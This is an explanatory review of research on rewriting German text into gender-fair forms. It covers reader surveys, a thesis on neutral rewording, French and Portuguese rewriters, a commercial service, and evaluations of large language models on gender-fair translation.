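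People's general opinions about wording may also differ from their reactions to a text. Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem (2026), in *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns*, asked 77 people about three Dutch translations of singular "they". When asked in general, participants found the plural pronoun chosen by a translation system less acceptable than the two used by human translators. But after they watched a 90-second clip with one of the three pronouns in the subtitles, their ratings did not differ significantly between the three. The small sample could explain this, since only 46 people remembered the pronouns correctly, and just ten of them had seen the machine's version.

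The rewriter's paragraphs averaged 2.93, just below the midpoint of the scale, so on average readers did not agree that they were gender-fair. Readers did find them fairer than the originals, which is what Amrhein and colleagues say in their abstract. The rewritten game instructions and news article averaged 1.86 and 2.21, so most readers probably still considered them unfair.

### A sympathetic sample

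The volunteers came from groups that care about this subject, and such people tend to like gender-fair language. The literature review *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language* found that interest in gender topics predicted attitudes in all three studies that examined it, though all three were about Swedish. In Textshuttle's own account, *Research for genderfair translation at Supertext*, Todesco (2023) obscured this by writing that "ordinary members of the public" had tested the approach.

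Amrhein and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for all German speakers. They do not consider this a problem, because people who reject gender-fair language can choose not to use a rewriter. This is a reasonable answer for writers, but the survey was about readers, who don't have that choice if a company runs its website through a rewriter.

A more representative study suggests that the wider public would be divided, but not sharply. In *Gender-Inclusive Language Shapes News Evaluations*, Halfmann, Schwenzer and Naab (2026) showed a representative sample of 812 adults in Germany two news articles on topics unrelated to gender. The articles used the masculine, the pair form or the star. The star slightly affected how credible people found the articles, depending on their attitude to gender-inclusive language. Opponents reacted emotionally to the star, but it did not lead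 them to argue against it mentally, and they unexpectedly became less sceptical of the media.

The pair form had no effect in this experiment, so a rewriter that produced it might annoy fewer people. But it would leave out non-binary readers, who made up a large part of the group the team wanted to help. Halfmann and colleagues' articles contained deliberately written star forms, not a model's mistakes, so the experiment cannot show how a general audience would react to faulty ones.

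### The missing ratings of understandability

The invitation told volunteers that they would rate the texts for understandability ("Verständlichkeit") as well as inclusivity. Amrhein and colleagues report only the ratings of gender-fairness and do not explain what happened to the understandability ratings, which would have been useful because the singular forms that the rewriter most often misses may also be the hardest to read.

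Friedrich and Krenz (2025), in *Comprehensibility of gender-fair language in German-language video lectures*, list earlier experiments that compared star forms with the masculine. They report each result as *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. A negative *d* means that the star made a text harder to understand. The three results for singular forms are −0.56, −1.05 and −1.16, all statistically significant. The four results for plurals range from −0.49 to 0.38, and only −0.49 is significant.

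In their own experiment, 272 people watched a lecture in one of two versions. The first used masculine forms, and the second used gender stars on the slides and a short pause (a glottal stop) in speech in place of the star. Viewers did not find the second version significantly harder to understand. But its star forms were plurals, and the one masculine singular, "der Lernende" (the learner), became the neutral plural "die Lernenden", so the result does not show whether singular star forms are harder to understand.

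The human version of the game instructions contains many singular forms. One clause reads "Vergisst ein\*e Spieler\*in das und ein\*e andere\*r bekommt es rechtzeitig ..." ("If a player forgets this and another notices in time"). Readers gave this version 4.03 for gender-fairness, but it may have been the hardest of the 18 texts to read. The rewriter left the clause in the masculine, which is less fair but probably easier to follow. Without the missing ratings, nobody can tell how much closing the rest of the gap in gender-fairness would reduce readability.

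Some of this difficulty may fade with practice. In *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution*, a word-recognition study, students accepted nouns with a star as quickly as masculine and feminine ones. Non-students were slower at first but largely caught up during the experiment.

A human editor could also avoid many of the singular stars. One sentence in the game instructions already begins with "Wer" ("whoever"), which marks no gender, and others could do the same. The rewriter never learned such rewording because the team searched only for forms that mark gender. Many professionals would probably want it. In *Gender-fair language in translation and post-editing* (2025), twelve professionals translated English texts into gender-fair German or corrected machine translations, and they clearly preferred to combine neutral rewording with forms such as the star.

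### Other gender-fair forms

The survey tested only the gender star, and the team told the volunteers this at the start. Amrhein and colleagues expect that another form would have changed some individual ratings, but not the finding that readers see the rewriter's texts as fairer than the originals. That is plausible for the colon or the underscore, which differ from the star by one character. Readers might respond differently to forms that change German more deeply.

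Paolucci, Lardelli and Gromann (2023), in *Gender-Fair Language in Translation*, tested some gender-fair forms of German. They gave ten people with training and experience in translation four English texts, mostly about non-binary people, that use singular "they". Each text came with four German translations. Two put a colon inside nouns and articles, as in "ei:ne Pira:tin" (a pirate), one with the pronoun "si:er" and the other with "xier". The other two used more radical systems that give German new endings. "A pirate" becomes "einens Piratens" in one and "einin Piratnin" in the other, which is called Sylvain.

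For each text, the participants picked the best and the worst translation and scored them from +4 to −4. The colon versions received 34 of the 40 votes for best and only one for worst. "Xier" had a slightly higher average score than "si:er" (2.13 against 2.05), but "si:er" received more votes for best (20 against 14). The Sylvain system received 28 of the 40 votes for worst. The winning versions scored only about 3 out of 5 for readability, though some participants said the new forms became easier to read as they went on.

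With ten participants and no version in ordinary masculine German, the study cannot show whether people prefer faulty gender-fair text to biased text. It does suggest that they favour forms close to those they already know, which supports the team's choice of the star for nouns. Pronouns for non-binary people are harder because German has no established equivalent of singular "they". The human version of the news article referred to Miller as "er\*sie", which joins the words for "he" and "she", and its rating of 3.67 was the lowest of the six human versions. Some readers may have felt that this pronoun did not suit a non-binary person. If so, even a rewriter that matched the human version perfectly would not have satisfied them.

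## Later tests, reuse and newer language models

The rewriter's developers ran both the newspaper test and the reader survey themselves. The next tests were in a bachelor's thesis that Renate Hauser submitted at the University of Zurich in June 2023. Sennrich and Amrhein, two of the developers, supervised it. Hauser wanted to know whether the method would also work for gender-neutral German, and she used the published rewriter for comparison.

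### The rewriter on web text

Hauser ran several systems on 300 short segments of web text and judged the results by hand. One system was Genderapp, an online tool that looks up gendered words in a crowd-sourced list and uses rules and statistics to fit neutral replacements into the sentence.

In the table, precision is the share of changed segments that needed a change. Recall is the share of segments needing a change that the system changed at all. The last three rows are percentages of the changed segments. "Completely correct" means that no gendered word remained, the grammar was right and the meaning was the same.

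| | 2023 rewriter | Genderapp |
|---|---|---|
| Segments changed | 48.00% | 78.33% |
| Precision | 94.44% | 93.19% |
| Recall | 59.65% | 97.33% |
| Grammatical | 70.14% | 55.74% |
| Meaning preserved | 96.53% | 82.55% |
| Completely correct | 47.92% | 42.18% |

The rewriter rarely changed a segment that didn't need it, and it almost always kept the meaning. But it missed about 40% of the segments that needed rewriting, and three in ten of its changes contained a grammar error. The 40% understates what it missed, because a segment counts as changed even if the system rewrote only one of several gendered words.

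The rewriter looks slightly better than Genderapp in the last row, but Genderapp changed far more segments, 235 of the 300 compared with the rewriter's 144. As a result, Genderapp produced about 99 completely correct segments and the rewriter about 69.

The test favoured Genderapp because Hauser found the segments by searching for words on Genderapp's own list. Genderapp's recall would probably be lower on text chosen differently. She also judged the rewriter on star forms but Genderapp on neutral wording, which more easily alters the meaning. Hauser describes no second annotator, so there is no measure of how far another reader would have agreed with her.

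She also ran an automatic count on 10,000 segments, in which the rewriter produced a gender-fair form for only 31% of the listed gendered words. Some of these words did not refer to people. "Anhänger", for example, can mean a supporter or a trailer. But in a hand check, only about 10% of the matches were of this kind, so they explain little of the shortfall. Errors in the automatic matching may explain more.

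Finally, Hauser tested the rewriter on 2,000 segments that should have stayed unchanged, half with neutral words from the list and half with no listed words. Its WER was 2.27%, compared with 0.17% on the non-gendered newspaper sentences and about 0.2% for her own models. Some of the changes may have been correct, because Hauser had estimated that about 7% of the segments her search labelled neutral still contained a gendered word, and a list of 2,345 entries can't cover every German noun for a person. Her own models also had an advantage because their training data included segments from the same search, which trained them to leave such text unchanged.

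### Why neutral wording was harder

Hauser had practical reasons for wanting a neutral rewriter. Companies often prefer neutral wording to avoid the argument over the star, and the city of Zurich's language rules do not allow the star in some texts, such as legal documents. She also had access to the free-text comments from the reader survey, in which some LGBTQ+ respondents said they preferred wording that mentions no gender.

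Neutral words have no common ending to search for, so she used Genderapp's list. More than half of the matches for neutral words were not about people, compared with about a tenth of those for gendered words. Searching for gendered words therefore found text about people more reliably, which overturned one of the arguments for Backward Augmentation.

That would seem to favour Forward Augmentation, but the targets would have been poor. When Hauser replaced gendered words with neutral ones from the list, only about 18% of the changed segments were grammatical. Genderapp's more careful replacements raised this to 56%, which would still have left nearly half of the targets with errors for a network to imitate. She therefore kept the reversed direction and trained three main versions:

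1. The first used sources in which she had swapped the neutral words for masculine or feminine ones from the list. Some came out as nonsense, such as a sentence about lamps made from "Trompeter" (trumpeters) and other used instruments.
2. For the second, she sent these sources through English and back, using the 2023 team's model with gender control, in the hope that translation would make them more fluent.
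3. For the third, she discarded translated sources that no longer contained a gendered word from the list.

The filter in the third version replaced the merging step. Neutral rewording often changes more of the sentence than the noun and its article, and merging would have undone those changes. The translation system also had a different role. The gendered words came from the list rather than from the system's bias, and translation was mainly used to repair the sentences around them.

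| Training data | Precision | Recall | Grammatical | Meaning preserved | Completely correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 92.92% | 46.05% | 50.00% | 51.79% | 15.18% |
| Word list and round trip | 85.04% | 47.37% | 55.91% | 62.20% | 28.35% |
| Word list, round trip and filter | 77.22% | 53.51% | 60.76% | 75.32% | 34.18% |

Each step improved the quality of the changes but also led to more unnecessary ones. The best version's German was more grammatical than Genderapp's, but it did worse on every other measure. It also mostly replaced single words. Hauser suspects that the network didn't learn freer rewording because the translations followed the structure of the original sentences too closely.

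Another experiment helps explain the gap between her models and the star rewriter. Hauser wrote template sentences such as "Das sehen auch die … so" ("The … see it that way too") and filled them with nouns that had appeared more or less often in training. Her models changed some feminine nouns that had appeared more than 10 times, but masculine nouns only once they had appeared about 1,000 times. The star rewriter also changed nouns that had never appeared in its training data, though it did better on common ones.

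A network can easily learn to add "\*in" because the ending works in much the same way for most nouns. Neutral wording follows no such pattern, since "Lehrer" (teacher) becomes "Lehrperson" but "Leser" (readers) becomes "Leserschaft". The star also makes suitable text easy to find.

### Rewriters for French and Portuguese

Two other teams built rewriters for languages with grammatical gender. Neither used a biased translation system, and only one reversed the training data.

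Lerner and Grouin (2024), in *Inclure*, worked on French, where writers can add a feminine ending after a dot, as in "doctorant.e" (PhD student). They searched web text for such forms and for pairs like "un doctorant ou une doctorante", then used rules to turn them into the ordinary masculine. This is Backward Augmentation, and they give a similar argument for it, though they don't cite the German work.

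Round-trip translation is less necessary for French than for German, because deleting the ending of "doctorant.e" already leaves the correct masculine. Lerner and Grouin fine-tuned an existing French model on 69,000 sentence pairs obtained from 681,000 web documents. This was far fewer pairs than the millions used for German.

On held-out sentences from the same collection, the model scored 92.83 BLEU (higher is better), compared with 76.30 for unchanged text. On 72 sentences from another source, mostly political speeches, the gain was much smaller, from 79.74 to 83.05. This is partly because BLEU measures how closely the output matches a reference text, and French has several equally good gender-fair forms. For a phrase about elected representatives, the model wrote "élues et élus" where the reference had "élu.e.s", and scored only 13. But the model also invented words, such as "Martiniciennes"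 for "Martiniquaises" (women from Martinique).

Lerner and Grouin trained a second model to turn inclusive French back into standard French. It scored 94.60 on the 72 outside sentences, compared with 86.63 for the rules that had produced its training data. The rules often failed to recognise inclusive forms, and the model had evidently learned to handle some of the forms they missed.

Veloso, Coheur and Ribeiro (2023), in *A Rewriting Approach for Gender Inclusivity in Portuguese*, considered round-trip translation but decided against it because gender-fair Portuguese text was inconsistent and there was no very large collection of it. Inconsistent sentences would have made faulty targets. For example, Portuguese speakers who avoid the masculine and feminine often use new forms ending in "-e", such as "amigue" (friend), but one example from Twitter has "minha amigue", with a feminine word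 for "my".

They used Forward Augmentation instead. Their program used a database of word meanings to identify nouns that referred to people, then changed those nouns and the words that agreed with them. They ran it on 25,000 sentences and fine-tuned a multilingual translation model on most of the resulting pairs. On 500 hand-corrected sentences, the average word error rate was 18.63% for unchanged text, 6.62% for the program's output and 7.47% for the fine-tuned model's output.

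This result weakens the claim that forward rules do not carry over from English to languages with more grammatical gender. The rules removed almost two thirds of the errors, although they needed a parser and a lot of handwritten grammar.

The outputs also show that faulty targets can mislead the network but don't always. In a greeting to a child, the rules changed "Bom dia" ("Good morning") to "Boe dia", as though "good" described the child, while the network correctly left the phrase unchanged. But both changed "gentil" (kind) to "gentile", even though "gentil" is the same for every gender.

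### Uses beyond gender and a commercial product

Amrhein and colleagues suggested that their approach could be extended to dialect, subjective wording and dialogue systems. The later rewriters from Zurich, France and Portugal all deal with gender, so none of them tests these ideas. Dialect seems plausible if someone can find enough well-written dialect text. A translation system that mostly produces the standard language would probably turn a dialect sentence into a standard one when translating it into another language and back. A model could then learn to write dialect from such sentence pairs.

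Textshuttle put the method to commercial use in August 2023, offering gender-fair translation into German and English in a test version of its website. According to Todesco, one model translated the text and a second then rewrote the translation. The German output used the colon ("Student:innen"), and the company planned to add the star later. Todesco says that early user feedback was positive but gives no figures.

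Translating first and then rewriting may lose information. A rewriter that receives only the German cannot distinguish a "Lehrerin" based on a "she" in the English from one that was a guess, and will probably write "Lehrer:in" in either case.

Textshuttle has since merged with the language-services company Supertext. On its website, Supertext lists gender-inclusive language as an extra that customers can request for German and English. In *Frequently asked questions and answers*, Supertext describes its current translator as a large language model developed in-house that covers 28 languages. The company does not say there whether a separate rewriter still produces the gender-inclusive wording or the translation model now does so.

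### Asking a language model instead

A general language model can attempt the task without training pairs made for it, because the user can ask for gender-fair wording. Pomerenke found GPT-3 unreliable for this in 2022. In 2023, Hauser tried ChatGPT as a source of training data, as did Veloso and colleagues. In one of Hauser's examples, the neutral version of a sentence about a patient combined the singular "die Person" with the plural pronoun "ihnen" ("them"), which is wrong in German. She took this as a hint that the reversed direction might suit language models too, since their mistakes seemed to occur more often in the neutral half of a pair.

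More recent studies have tested such models on translation into German. In *Glitter* (Pranav, Hackenbuchner and colleagues, 2025), professional translators translated English passages of about four sentences into gender-fair German. The team first tested two systems, the commercial Tower Vesuvius and the open model EuroLLM 9B, without instructions about gender. Both used masculine forms for about 84% of the tested nouns when the English left the gender open, and for more than 80% even when the passage stated that people of all genders were included.

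The bias that the 2023 team exploited therefore persisted, and systems like those in *Glitter* could probably still produce biased source text for training a rewriter.

Pranav and colleagues then prompted three open models for gender-fair translations, with prompts ranging from a single instruction to worked examples and several rounds of revision. EuroLLM mostly used gendered forms, while the larger Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 72B used gender-fair forms almost everywhere. With the simplest prompt, Gemma used a gendered form in only 21.6% of the Wikipedia passages that made the gender clear, and Qwen in only 15.1%. GPT-4.1 assigned these labels, and its judgements had agreed well, though not perfectly, with human ones.

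Gemma and Qwen thus often hid the gender of people whose gender the text gives, as the 2023 rewriter does. Amrhein and colleagues chose this behaviour for their rewriter, whereas *Glitter* instructed the models to use gender-fair wording only where it was appropriate.

In *Reasoning About Gender*, Di Natale, Schlutter and colleagues (2026) compared two DeepSeek models on 272 Italian sentences based on legal and administrative texts: R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and V3, which answers directly. They prompted both models to translate the sentences into German that includes people beyond women and men. Where the Italian referred only to women and men, as in "il lavoratore o la lavoratrice" (the male or female worker), R1 produced a non-binary German form in 67.1% of cases and V3 in 44.3%. Across all sentences, 10.3% of R1's translations of the tested words and 22.4% of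 V3's were incoherent or marked only one gender.

Some of the mistakes resemble those of the 2023 rewriter. R1 wrote "Die Kandidat:in" with only a feminine article, and both DeepSeek models produced compounds that begin with a masculine noun, such as "Bürgerservice" (citizens' service).

In other respects they went further than the rewriter. R1 translated a phrase for a male or female auditor as "die revisionsführende Person" ("the person conducting the audit"), a kind of rewording Hauser's models rarely managed. It also correctly formed "Rechtsanwalt/-anwältin" (lawyer), where the vowel changes. But reasoning did not make whole sentences more consistent. Of the sentences in which either model used a non-binary form for the tested word, about one in seven still marked gender elsewhere.

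Organisations may also want a language model to write gender-fair German from the start. Schmidt and Hess, in *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (2026), developed a way to check whether instructions to the model achieve this. They wrote 150 German prompts and had a second language model score the answers for gendered forms. They used these scores to test an instruction they had refined over several rounds.

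The closest comparison between a language model and a dedicated rewriter is for French. In *GeNRe*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) replaced masculine plurals with collective nouns, so that "lecteurs" (readers) became "lectorat" (readership). They wrote rules based on a dictionary of 315 such nouns, then used Forward Augmentation again by fine-tuning two smaller models on the rules' output. They also gave the dictionary to Claude 3 Opus, a general model from Anthropic, which performed nearly as well as the rules.

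None of these studies makes such a comparison for the German rewriter. Pranav and colleagues and Di Natale and colleagues tested translation from another language, Schmidt and Hess assessed newly written text, and Doyen and Todirascu worked on French. Their percentages are not comparable with the rewriter's WER on newspaper sentences or Hauser's count of correct changes, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The models in *Glitter* and the DeepSeek study are also no longer the strongest available. A fairly simple direct test would be to give a current model the 1,500 newspaper sentences from 2023, ask it to use gender stars, and score both systems against the same references.
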